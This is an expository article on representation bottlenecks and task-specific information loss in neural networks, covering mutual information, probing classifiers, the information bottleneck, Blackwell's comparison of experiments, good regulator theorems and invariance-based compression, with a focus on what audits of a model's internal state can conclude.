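# Representation bottlenecks and task-specific information loss: judging what a neural network's internal state can be used for

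## Internal states, bottlenecks and the two questions an audit can ask

A neural network computes its answer in steps, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the answer make up the network's internal state, also called its representation. Training adjusts the steps until the answers are right, without optimizing the state for any other use. Information in the input that is irrelevant to the task may therefore be lost, or may remain by chance. Researchers call this loss task-specific information loss. They use the term representation bottleneck for a narrow point in the network where information, once lost, is unavailable to all later steps. Both matter to anyone who wants to use a trained network's state for a purpose its developers did not intend.

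Chest X-rays are a well-studied case. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect 14 conditions, including pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The networks were not trained to recognise a patient's race, but an auditor may still want to know whether their internal states encode it, since a diagnosis that relies on race could serve some patients worse than others. To test this, the auditor usually freezes the network's learned weights, removes the last layer, which turned internal numbers into disease predictions, and trains a new last layer to predict each patient's self-reported race from the same numbers. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applies the same test to eye and skin images, and to age and sex as well as race.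 If the new layer predicts race well, the frozen network's internal numbers contained information about race. It is much less clear what this implies about the diagnoses, or what the auditor should conclude if the new layer predicts race badly.

### Input, state, target and audited property

Four variables describe such a test. The input X is what the network receives, here an X-ray image. The state Z is the set of internal activations under study. Activations are the numbers a network computes afresh for each input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. The target Y is what the network is trained to predict, here the disease labels. The audited property Q is what the auditor wants to know, here the patient's race. For a language model, X is the text so far, Y is the next token (a word or part of one), and Q might be whether the person writing is in danger.

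*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) uses X, Z and Y in the same way and compares the training of language models to lossy compression. An MP3 file saves space by discarding frequencies that human ears mostly miss, and a JPEG discards colour variations that human eyes hardly see. The MP3 is fine for listening, but a zoologist could not recover the ultrasonic part of the recording from it, however good her equipment. In a neural network, Y determines what can be discarded, as human hearing does for an MP3, so an auditor who asks about Q may find that the necessary information is gone.

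The auditor also has to choose a reading point, which is the layer, token position or set of activations to read from. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, read at the last token of each social media post, at every layer. They chose the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only the activations at that position can contain information from the whole post.

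A bottleneck is a point in the network that everything used later must pass through and that may hold less than the input did. It takes several forms:

- **A pooled vector.** Many image networks average their features over all positions in the picture into one vector, and the prediction layer sees only that vector.
- **A recurrent state.** Some networks read a sequence item by item and carry forward a vector of fixed size. Early translation systems worked this way, and *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) named the difficulty: the network had to squeeze a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. A tutorial, *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), points out that the vector is the same size for a sentence of one word and a sentence of 100. The remedy was attention, which lets the network look back at every position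 in the source.
- **One token's activations.** If a developer attaches a safety classifier to the last token, the classifier knows about the text only what reached that token.
- **A compressed memory.** An assistant that summarises a long conversation and deletes the transcript can later use only what the summary kept.

A reading point need not be a bottleneck, and auditors can easily confuse the two. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, later tokens can attend to the activations of earlier ones, so a property missing from one token's activations may be present in another's, and the model can still use it. But if an audit fails to find Q at a true bottleneck and Q really is missing there, it is also missing for every later step that has no other access to the input.

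### Counting what a state carries

Mutual information puts a number on "carries". It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. With H for uncertainty (entropy) and H(A|B) for the uncertainty about A that remains to someone who knows B, the definition is

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Suppose the input X is the pair of results from tossing a fair penny and a fair dime. Each result has 1 bit of uncertainty, so X has 2 bits. The state Z records only the number of heads. Half the time the count is zero or two, which reveals how the penny landed. The other half, the count is one, and the penny's result is as uncertain as before. On average the count removes half a bit of uncertainty about the penny, so I(Z; penny) = 0.5 bits.

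Now let the penny be the target Y and the dime the audited property Q. A state that copies only the penny carries 1 bit about Y and nothing about Q, while one that copies both coins carries 1 bit about each. Both states are sufficient, meaning that they allow as good a prediction of Y as the full input does. A training loss that scores only predictions of Y therefore cannot distinguish them, but an auditor testing for Q could.

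A state that records only whether the two coins match carries 0 bits about the penny and 0 bits about the dime, but anyone who has the state and learns how the penny landed can work out how the dime landed. This is a concern for privacy audits, because a state that reveals nothing about a sensitive attribute on its own can still reveal it when combined with other data.

What happens to these bits as the computation goes on? The data processing inequality sets a ceiling. If the network computes a later state Z′ from Z alone, then Z′ cannot carry more information about the input than Z did, nor more about any property of the input:

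I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z) and I(Q;Z′) ≤ I(Q;Z).

This is because anyone who has Z can run the later step to obtain Z′, so anything about Q that can be worked out from Z′ can also be worked out from Z, and possibly more. We can split the information that Z and Z′ jointly carry about Q in two ways: I(Q;Z) + I(Q;Z′|Z) = I(Q;Z′) + I(Q;Z|Z′), where the bar means "for someone who already has". The term I(Q;Z′|Z) is zero because Z′ adds nothing about Q for someone who has Z. The term I(Q;Z|Z′) cannot be negative, so I(Q;Z) is at least as large as I(Q;Z′). This holds even if the later step includes random noise, as long as the noise has no connection with Q.

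The inequality applies only when a state is computed from the earlier state alone. One token's activations at layer 20 of a transformer also draw on other tokens' activations at layer 19, so they can carry more information about the text than the same token's activations did at layer 19. The limit therefore applies to all the activations of layer 19 taken together. The inequality also measures the information available to an ideal reader with unlimited skill. A deep layer can represent a property in a simpler form than an early layer did, and a simple reader will then recover it more accurately from the deep layer, even though no information has been added.

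The same reasoning applies to the network's last steps. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a language model from its final state to a score for each candidate answer, and then to the answer with the highest score. Uncertainty about the correct answer cannot decrease along that path. In the paper's counterexample, a model always gives answer zero, even though another of its scores determines the correct answer exactly. An auditor who saw only the model's answers would wrongly conclude that it had no information about the correct answer.

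### Probes, and three findings to keep apart

A probe is a small model trained to predict the audited property from a frozen network's state. The new last layer in the X-ray audit was a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network trained to label texts by sentiment and a probe trained to predict each word's part of speech from the network's activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which are inputs for which the auditor already knows Q. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the results; more flexible probes add a hidden layer. Belinkov treats probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the state and the property, and he stresses that the score depends on the probe and its labelled data as well as on the network.

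A probe's high accuracy is more informative than its low accuracy. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take high accuracy as evidence that the property is present, provided that controls rule out a probe that has merely fitted noise. Low accuracy suggests either that the property is absent or that the probe is too weak, and they list "not encoded" as an improper conclusion from a low score. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may never use what the probe found. An auditor can therefore distinguish three cases that people tend to conflate when they talk about what a model "knows": the property is absent, it is present but the probe can't read it, or it is present but the network doesn't use it.

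Picture the order slip that a waiter passes to a restaurant kitchen. The slip is a bottleneck, as the cooks never see the guests.

*Absent* means that the state does not carry the property. Nobody wrote the guest's name on the slip, so two guests who order the same meal at the same table produce the same slip, and nobody can tell from it which guest ordered. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes a similar case in a language model. A controller sees a few selected internal features and must decide whether the model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. The policy is to help when the user's authorisation is verified and to ask for clarification when the evidence is missing. If both cases produce identical features, the controller has to treat them alike, however much it is trained. A property can also be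 partly absent, as the half bit about the penny showed.

*Unreadable* means that the state carries the property in a form that the reader cannot extract. For example, another waiter can tell that the squiggle in the corner of the slip marks a regular guest, but a new manager cannot. Because readability depends on the reader, researchers distinguish the information in a state from the usable information, which is the part that a specified and limited class of readers can extract. Li and Shen make this distinction exact for their controller. They show that its excess loss, compared with the best possible controller that sees everything, is the sum of three gaps: one from information missing in the features, one from restrictions on the rules the controller may use, and one from imperfect fitting of the rule. All three can be above zero at once, but only the information gap corresponds to absence.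 The fitting gap comes from the auditor's own procedure, for instance from using too few labelled examples, and a careless audit will wrongly attribute it to the network.

*Unused* means that the property is readable from the state but the network's behaviour does not depend on it. The till prints the time clearly at the top of the slip, but the cooks make the same dish at seven as at nine. Glocker and colleagues explain how this happens using a chart of points, each blue or orange and each a cross or a circle. Two features fix where a point lies. Colour may depend on one weighted combination of these features and shape on another. A network that learned both features in order to sort by colour has also made shape readable, though it does not use shape to sort. But if colour and shape are correlated in the data, solving one task partly solves the other, and the auditor cannot separate the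 two. An auditor cannot distinguish these situations by probe accuracy alone. To show that the network uses a property, the auditor has to alter that property inside the state and see whether the output changes.

### Two audit questions that need opposite evidence

An audit can ask whether a model holds knowledge of Q, and the answer is yes only if information about Q is present in the model's internal state. For example, a moderation team may hope that a language model trained to predict the next token also encodes whether the writer of a post is at risk, or a developer may hope that the state separates false statements from true ones. One reader that works on fresh data, at one reading point, is enough to show that the information is present. A failure is inconclusive, because another reader or another layer might have worked.

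The reader's success still needs interpretation. By the data processing inequality, the raw input carries at least as much information about Q as any state computed from it, so the presence of that information alone is a poor definition of knowledge. The team wants the network to have processed the input enough that a simple reader can recover Q. The reader may also be detecting something other than Q. For example, a probe that appears to find grammatical categories in a language model may only be recognising individual words (*Beyond Decodability*, 2026).

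An auditor can answer yes to "Is the model free of Q?" only if no reader can recover Q from the model's internal state. A hospital that shares its network's states for brain scans, for example, does not want recipients to recover facts about the patients, and a company with a speech model may need to show that its activations do not reveal who is speaking. A single successful reader refutes the claim that Q is absent, but no finite number of failures proves it. Without an argument from how the developer built the state, an auditor can certify only that readers of a stated kind, given a stated amount of labelled data, did not recover Q.

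If a probe is too weak to detect information in a network's internal state, an audit looking for knowledge misses an opportunity, while an audit checking that knowledge is absent gives a false clearance. A party that wants the clearance therefore has a motive to keep the probe weak.

| Finding | Does the model hold knowledge of Q? | Is the model free of Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No, at this reading point | Yes, at this reading point |
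| Unreadable | Yes, but this reader cannot get at it | No, a stronger reader may recover it |
| Unused | Yes, though its behaviour does not depend on it | No for disclosure, yes for influence on the output |

The split answer in the last row often causes confusion. If the worry is disclosure, it doesn't help that the network ignores Q, because whoever receives the state can attach their own reader. If the worry is that race sways a diagnosis, "unused" is the result the auditor hopes for. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, object that people often treat such worries about medical models as a single problem. They separately measure how strongly the state encodes demographics, how much diagnostic errors differ between groups, and how easily an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the training data. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model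 representations of brain MRI* (2026) likewise distinguishes re-identifying a person from inferring an attribute such as sex. An auditor can't say which finding would count as a pass without first writing down which harm is at stake.

An auditor starts with the training objective, which determines what a state must keep, and with the points where the network is too narrow to keep more than that. The auditor then considers whether training removes the information the target does not need or only makes it hard to read, and what researchers have found in classifiers, image encoders, sequence predictors and planning agents. After forming expectations from this work, the auditor can probe the model and decide what conclusions a successful or failed reading supports.

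## Work out what the training objective obliges the state to keep

Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising log loss. The network assigns a probability to every possible value of the target Y, and its loss is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to the correct value. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits. The average loss is lowest when q equals the true probabilities p(y|x), which are the chances of each target value given the input x. For any forecast q, the average loss exceeds this minimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q), which is zero only if q equals p.

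Now suppose that the last layers of the network receive nothing but the state Z. They can reach the lowest possible loss only if the state determines the true probabilities:

p(y|z) = p(y|x)

for every target value y and every input x that can occur. A state that meets this condition is sufficient. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives a quick way to recognise one that does not: look for two inputs that produce the same state but have different true probabilities. The last layers have to give both inputs the same forecast, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

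Log loss only requires the state to keep the information needed to compute the predictive distribution p(y|x). If two inputs have the same p(y|x), the network can give them the same state without increasing the loss, whatever else distinguishes them. The objective therefore guarantees that the state keeps a property Q only if Q can be worked out from p(y|x). Training may preserve other properties too.

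Chedid's example uses strings of As and Bs generated by picking one of two biased coins at random and tossing it repeatedly. One coin gives A 80% of the time and the other 20%. After AAB, the A-favouring coin is four times as likely as the other to be the one in use, so its probability is 0.8, and the chance of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This forecast depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs. The difference is 1 for AAB, ABA, BAA and a single A, so all four strings give the same forecast. A network that predicts the next letter perfectly must keep this difference. It must also keep the probability that the A-favouring coin is in use, even if nothing in its training referred to coins, because that probability follows from the forecast: (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. It can discard the order of the letters and how many there were.

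The predictive distribution often gives only partial information about a property Q. For example, a patient's disease risks give some indication of her age. The objective then guarantees I(Q; p(Y|X)) bits about Q, the amount the predictive distribution itself carries. Every sufficient state determines that distribution, so by the data processing inequality it must carry at least as much information about Q.

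This also limits what an auditor can count on finding inside the network. If the network predicts perfectly, its output probabilities contain everything about Q that the objective guarantees will be in the state just before the output. A probe on that state may well find more, but the auditor would be relying on information that the objective doesn't require, and a retrained version of the network might not have it.

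### Guaranteed, optional and penalised properties

The rule lets an auditor sort properties before running any probe.

| Class | When it applies | Example for a network that detects fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | Q is a function of p(y\|x) | Whether the patient's risk of fluid is above 50% |
| Optional | Q differs between inputs with the same p(y\|x), and nothing in training works against it | The brand of the scanner, if it has no connection with the disease |
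| Penalised | Part of the training, or a later edit, works against Q | The angle of the image, if training rewards the same state for rotated copies |

A developer can penalise a network for keeping a property in its state in several ways. An invariance objective rewards the network for producing the same state for inputs that differ in a chosen respect, such as rotation. A compression term increases the loss with every bit the state keeps about the input, so it discourages keeping any property that the rest of the objective doesn't require. Deliberate erasure targets one property. For example, a developer can train a second network to predict Q from the state, and train the main network to make those predictions fail.

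A penalty can conflict with the guarantee. If Q is a function of the predictive distribution, the network cannot remove Q and still predict perfectly, so the outcome depends on how heavily the developer weights each term. Suppose a hospital wants to erase age from a network that detects an age-related disease. Accurate risk predictions reveal something about patients' ages, so erasing age completely would make the predictions worse. The developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and an auditor should ask what the developer decided. The auditor also has to measure whether the penalty worked, because "penalised" describes only the training loss.

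### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, put prediction and compression into a single objective. They defined the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about another signal, such as what an image of a face reveals about the person's name. They then looked for a short code for the input that preserves as much of this information as possible. In the letters used here, one chooses a rule p(z|x) for turning inputs into states so as to minimise

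I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

I(X;Z) is the number of bits the state keeps about the input, whether or not they are relevant to the target. I(Y;Z) is the number of bits it keeps about the target, and because this term is subtracted, keeping them lowers the objective. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* describes how compression dominates as β approaches zero and prediction dominates as β grows without limit.

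In the penny and dime example, with the penny as target, a state that records nothing scores 0, one that copies the penny scores 1 − β, and one that copies both coins scores 2 − β. Lower scores are better. With β = 3 the scores are 0, −2 and −1, so copying only the penny is best. Under log loss alone, copying the penny and copying both coins would tie. The compression term favors the penny alone because recording the dime adds 1 bit to the state without improving the prediction. With β below 1 the best state is empty. A state can't carry more bits about the target than about the input, so any information it stores would raise the score by more than the resulting prediction lowers it.

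A minimal sufficient state is a sufficient state that keeps as little as possible about the input. It gives two inputs the same state exactly when they have the same predictive distribution, so it carries only the guaranteed information. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, which led Tishby and his co-authors to use a trade-off instead of an exact requirement. For prediction from a finite set of inputs, the predictive distribution is always an exact minimal sufficient state, but it may compress hardly anything. If every input has slightly different probabilities for the target, the state has to tell every input apart.

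The ordinary training loss has no I(X;Z) term, so it doesn't force a network towards the minimal state. Conklin and colleagues measured how far language models compress anyway, but a measured tendency gives less assurance than a requirement in the loss would.

### What it costs to forget

In real text, nearly every passage has its own next-token distribution, so the rule, read strictly, requires a perfect language model to keep almost everything. But no trained model is perfect, and discarding a small difference between distributions raises the loss very little. The auditor therefore needs to know how much the loss would rise if the state discarded Q.

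Chedid gives a formula for this, which he credits to Silva and colleagues (2024). Let q be the forecast that the trained network makes from the state. Its average excess over the lowest possible loss is

E[D(p(y|x) ‖ q)] = I(Y;X|Z) + E[D(p(y|z) ‖ q)].

The term I(Y;X|Z) is the loss due to the state. It measures how much the full input would still help to predict the target once the state is known, and it is zero exactly when the state is sufficient. The other term is the error of the prediction head, the layers that turn the state into a forecast. A better head can reduce this error to zero, but it cannot recover information that the state has lost.

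In Chedid's worked example, two equally common contexts lead to the same state. The next token is "a" with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other. The best forecast from the merged state is 0.5, and its average loss is 0.53 bits higher than that of the best forecast from the full context. If the head forecasts 0.6 instead, the loss rises by another 0.03 bits. Improving the head removes the 0.03 bits, but only a state that separates the two contexts can remove the 0.53.

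If the two probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, merging the contexts would raise the loss by only about 0.0003 bits. If the pair with 0.9 and 0.1 made up only one context in 10,000, merging them would raise the average loss by about 0.00005 bits per prediction. The network can therefore discard a property in the guaranteed class while barely raising the loss, either because the property hardly changes the next token or because it seldom comes up. This matters for safety audits, which often concern rare situations. For example, a sign that a writer is in danger may change the next word only slightly, and only in a tiny share of the training text.

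Neither part of the excess can be negative, so if the total excess is small, the part due to the state must also be small. But the auditor of a language model sees only the loss, not the excess. Some of that loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove, and nobody knows exactly how much. A low loss therefore suggests that the state keeps information that predicts the target, but it doesn't give a precise limit on what the state has dropped.

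### A walker on five positions

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting small enough to work out by hand. A walker starts at one end of a line of numbered positions. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, choosing with equal probability among the legal moves, which are those that keep it on the line. The network sees the moves so far and predicts the next one. The paper uses lines of two to five positions. The example here uses five, and the audited property Q is the walker's position.

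| Position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same next-move distribution, so the objective only requires the state to keep which of three groups the walker is in: {1}, {2, 3, 4} or {5}. This grouping is the next-token partition, which normally groups situations by which next tokens are legal. Grouping by predictive distribution can be finer, but here the two groupings are the same because the walker picks evenly among its legal moves.

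If the five positions are equally likely, a state that records the position carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A state that records only the group carries

2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits.

The missing 0.95 bits are the uncertainty about which of the three middle positions the walker occupies. The best guess from the coarse state is always right at the two ends and right a third of the time in the middle, for an overall accuracy of 1/5 + 1/5 + (3/5)(1/3) = 60%, compared with 20% for guessing without the state. The network has learned the group perfectly and nothing more about the position, but an auditor who saw a probe score of 60% might conclude that it had learned the position imperfectly.

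The 60% figure depends on the length of the line and on how often the walker visits each position. If there are S equally likely positions, and S is at least three, the reader is right 3/S of the time. For a line of 100 positions that is 3%, yet the network's predictions of the next move would still be perfect. On a long walk the positions are not quite equally likely, because the walker visits each middle position 1.5 times as often as each end. On the five-position line this lowers the reader's score to 7/13, or 54%.

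The coarse state scores better than the full one on the bottleneck objective at any β, because both carry 0.22 bits about the next move, but the full state takes 2.32 bits to store and the coarse one takes 1.37. The empty state scores better than both unless β is above about 6.2, because knowing a walker's position doesn't help much to predict its next move.

All this assumes that the state is used only to predict the next move. A recurrent network's state must also support later predictions, because the network carries forward a single state and has no further access to earlier moves. Suppose the state is the same at positions 2 and 3. If the walker then moves left, it arrives at 1 or 2, but the network computes the same new state in both cases, because the old state and the move are the same. Moving left again is illegal at 1 and legal at 2, so the network's prediction must be wrong in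 at least one case. In the same way, a step right separates 3 from 4, and a step left separates 2 from 4. A recurrent network that predicts every future move perfectly must therefore keep all five positions distinct, which takes 2.32 bits.

A transformer can instead attend to all the earlier moves when the next one arrives, and recompute the position as 1, plus the number of moves to the right, minus the number to the left. Its activations at the last token and last layer need to carry only the group. The network still has to compute whether the walker has reached an end, but the objective doesn't require it to store the position in any one place or in a simple form. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, the transformer did consistently worse than recurrent and state-space networks when adapted to new tasks based on position. That result is consistent with this difference in what the networks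 have to store, but doesn't prove that the difference is the cause.

The target Y in the central rule is everything the training loss scores that can get information about the input only through the reading point. At the last token's final layer in a transformer, Y may be only the next token. In a recurrent state, Y includes all later predictions, so the same loss on the same data can guarantee that the state keeps Q in one architecture but not in another.

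### When one state is better for every use

Adding more targets increases what a state must keep. The statistician David Blackwell studied what an experiment must provide to serve every possible use. He used "experiment" to mean anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown fact. A neural network's state is an experiment in this sense, and the unknown fact W is whatever a future user wants to know.

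A state Z′ is a garbling of another state Z if someone could imitate Z′ perfectly by processing Z, perhaps with random noise, without learning anything more about W. Blackwell's theorem is that Z′ is a garbling of Z exactly when Z is at least as good as Z′ for every decision about W, under any loss function and any prior beliefs about W (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

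If Z′ is a garbling of Z, then someone who has Z can imitate Z′ and follow any strategy that works with Z′. Conversely, if Z′ is not a garbling of Z, then Z′ is the better state for at least one decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof of this converse for finite sets, based on one by de Oliveira. Each strategy can be written as a table with the probability of every action for every possible W. A person can mix two strategies by flipping a coin between them, so the tables achievable with Z form a convex set, which means that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. When the possible actions are to announce a value of Z′, someone who sees Z′ can announce the value they see. If the resulting table is also achievable with Z, then Z′ is a garbling of Z. If it isn't, the table lies outside the convex set, and a flat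 surface separates the two. The coefficients of that surface define a set of payoffs under which someone with Z′ does strictly better than anyone with Z.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy direction of the theorem, but proved the other direction only for a W with two possible values. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to infinitely many outcomes.

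If W is the input itself, any state from which the input can't be rebuilt is worse than the input for some decision. A developer who calls such a state "general-purpose" must therefore have a limited range of purposes in mind.

When two states both lose information, often neither is better for every use. On the five-position line, the coarse state, which records the group, carries 1.37 bits, while a state that records only whether the position is odd or even carries 0.97. The coarse state is better for predicting the next move. But the odd-even state always shows whether the walker is on an even position, while the best guess from the coarse state is right only 80% of the time. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) concludes more generally that the amount of information does not determine which of two states is more useful, because usefulness depends on how much of that information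 is relevant to the decision. An auditor who knows only that a model's state carries many bits about the input therefore cannot tell whether those bits include Q.

Blackwell's theorem assumes a user who can make the best possible use of any state, so it addresses whether information is missing from the state, not how hard that information is to extract. A state that is better for every use in Blackwell's sense may still be harder for a linear probe to read.

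### States that must serve goals not yet known

Few systems have to serve every use, but many store information before its use is known. An assistant, for example, may read a document before it receives the question. Researchers have long tried to prove that such systems must contain a model of the world. These attempts began in 1970, when Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that a regulator can do its job well only if it is a model of what it controls. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to control an outcome, such as a thermostat controlling a room's temperature.

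Conant and Ashby's actual result is much weaker. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls their paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible and adds no unnecessary randomness. They show that its action is a function of the condition of the system, and they call any such function a model. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition is far too broad. If the ground slopes so that a golfer's ball always rolls into the hole, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator. Its angle counts as a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, but the putter doesn't model anything. Thobani also points out that the proof covers only some good regulators.

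Wentworth's repair turns on memory. The regulator first makes an observation X and stores a state Z. Later it learns its goal G, and it chooses an action using only Z and G. How well the action turns out depends on the condition of the system, W. Wentworth assumes that:

- the regulator always makes the best possible decision, in the sense of maximum expected utility;
- information arrives in two rounds, so the regulator has to store what it needs from the observation until it learns the goal;
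- the stored state carries as little information as possible while still allowing the best decisions;
- the set of possible goals is rich enough, meaning that whenever two observations support different beliefs about the system, there is at least one goal for which the best action differs.

Under these conditions, the stored state corresponds one to one with the posterior p(W|x), which gives the probability of each possible condition of the system given the observation x.

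The proof is short if one also assumes, as Wentworth does for simplicity, that there is only one best strategy, where a strategy is a full plan of which action to take for each goal. Suppose two observations have the same posterior. Then the regulator faces the same problem after both, so the best strategy is the same, and a state that carries as little information as possible will not distinguish them. Now suppose two observations have different posteriors. Since the set of goals is rich, the best actions differ for some goal, so the best strategies differ. The regulator must choose its strategy using only the stored state, so the states must differ too. Two observations therefore lead to the same state exactly when they have the same posterior.

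The argument that different posteriors need different states does not assume that the state stores as little as possible. An auditor who hopes that the state holds knowledge of W therefore needs only good decisions and a rich set of goals. Showing that the state contains nothing except the posterior does require that assumption, and ordinary training does not enforce it.

Richness is a demanding condition. Suppose a goal requires a yes-or-no choice, and "yes" is best whenever the probability of some event is above 70%. This goal separates a posterior of 60% from one of 80%, but not 80% from 90%. A state is forced to keep the exact probability only if the goals have many different thresholds. The recurrent network on the line is a simple case where the condition holds, because the later moves serve as the goals and together separate all five positions. For a large language model, the text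 that follows a passage can depend on very many facts about the passage, so richness is plausible for facts that often affect later text in the training data, but not for those that rarely do.

The repair escapes Thobani's golf example, because where no goal changes the best angle, the smallest adequate state is empty, and an empty state contains no model. It also makes a claim about what the regulator stores, which earlier versions did not. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which extends the original result to regulators that see only part of the system, stresses that this result and its predecessors describe only how a regulator's inputs relate to its outputs, not what happens inside it. A commenter on that post made the more basic objection that a room thermostat keeps the temperature steady without modelling anything, so the theorem doesn't describe real control systems.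 The post's author replied that the theorem was a toy model and pretty useless for most practical control problems.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as new inputs arrive. The theorem needs hardly any assumptions, but it allows the beliefs to be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so any belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on what she has found out. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a model is partly imposed by the observer, who chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and how to interpret its states.

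This limits what an auditor can conclude from any of these theorems. Wentworth's result depends on the choice of system W and the set of goals. If no goal depends on Q, the theorem gives no reason to expect Q in the state. Even if the theorem applies, "one to one" does not specify the encoding, so a network could store the posterior in a scrambled form that a simple probe cannot read.

### Tasks that ignore chosen transformations

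Developers often need a state to serve more than one target but not every possible use. They don't know the future tasks, but they do know what those tasks will ignore. For example, hardly any task on photographs depends on small changes in brightness or cropping. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out how many bits a state needs to serve all tasks that ignore a given set of changes.

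"Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction" starts by treating some inputs as equivalent, such as all rotated copies of one image. A task is invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same p(y|x). The paper then defines a maximal invariant, a function M(X) that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent, so its value labels each group of equivalent inputs. If the inputs are vectors and equivalence means rotation, length is a maximal invariant, because two vectors have the same length exactly when one can be rotated into the other.

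Naming the group is itself an invariant task, and Dubois and colleagues show that it is the hardest one. If a state allows someone to predict M(X) with a loss of at most δ bits, it serves every other invariant task with an excess loss of at most δ. The smallest number of bits that achieves this is

H(M(X)) − δ,

as long as δ is smaller than H(M(X)). For perfect prediction on all invariant tasks, the state needs H(M(X)) bits, and accepting one more bit of loss saves exactly one bit of storage. The result holds for log loss when M takes countably many values, and the authors prove similar results for squared error.

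A simple example is a sequence of n fair coin flips. Storing the sequence takes n bits. If the future tasks ignore the order of the flips, it is enough to store the number of heads, and the bits needed for that grow only with the logarithm of n. For 1,000 flips, the number of heads takes about 6 bits on average.

Dubois and colleagues also trained image compressors on this principle. The training loss penalises the number of bits in the state, as the information bottleneck does, but rewards keeping the information needed to identify the original image from an altered copy. One version rebuilds the original image, and the other only recognises which altered copies come from the same original. For one handwritten digit, an ordinary neural compressor needed 130 bits and the version that rebuilds the image needed 48. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their general-purpose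 compressor used over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG without making classification worse.

For this kind of training, an auditor can use M(X) to sort properties into two classes. Training penalises the state for keeping anything that varies within a group of equivalent inputs, such as the angle of a photograph if the developer chose rotation. Anything that can be worked out from M(X) is guaranteed to be kept, even if the developer never thought of it. This second class can be very large. If the only alterations are small crops and changes of brightness, M(X) is in effect the original image, and the state has to distinguish almost every image in the collection. For a medical archive, a well-trained state must therefore retain enough to recognise an individual scan, and probably much about the patient. The choice of alterations can also remove something an auditor needs. If they include strong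 changes of colour, images of lighter and darker skin may end up in the same group, and training then doesn't require the state to keep the difference.

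## Find the points where the state is too small for every use

A training objective can require a network to keep more information than its state can hold. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so if the network has to tell apart more than 2^b situations, at least two of them must share a state. When n situations are equally likely and n > 2^b, even an ideal reader names the right one with probability at most 2^b/n. For example, a recurrent network with a two-bit state has four states for the walker's five positions, so nobody can recover the position more than 80% of the time. A different objective could change which positions share a state, but at least two would still share one.

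Vectors in large networks have far more room than this. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so a perfectly packed vector could hold about 3,900 tokens, or several pages of text. Trained networks are unlikely to come close, since later layers would have to be sensitive to the last digit of every number. The bound matters most when a fixed-size state has to represent input of varying length, as in a recurrent network.

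Later steps can also be too limited to use all the bits in a state. Researchers have studied such limits closely in search engines that store one vector per document and in the memory where a transformer stores its context.

### One vector per document

Many search systems use an embedding model, a network that turns each document into one vector before any search. When a user enters a query, the model turns it into a vector too. The system scores each document by the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. The document's vector is a bottleneck because the system ranks the document by that vector alone, whatever the user wants to know.

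The difficulty here is that the system can only compute a dot product, which can't decode an arbitrary code. Storage isn't the problem. There are about 8 × 10^311 ways to choose 100 documents from 50,000, so it takes about 1,036 bits to identify one such set, which would fit into 65 numbers of 16 bits.
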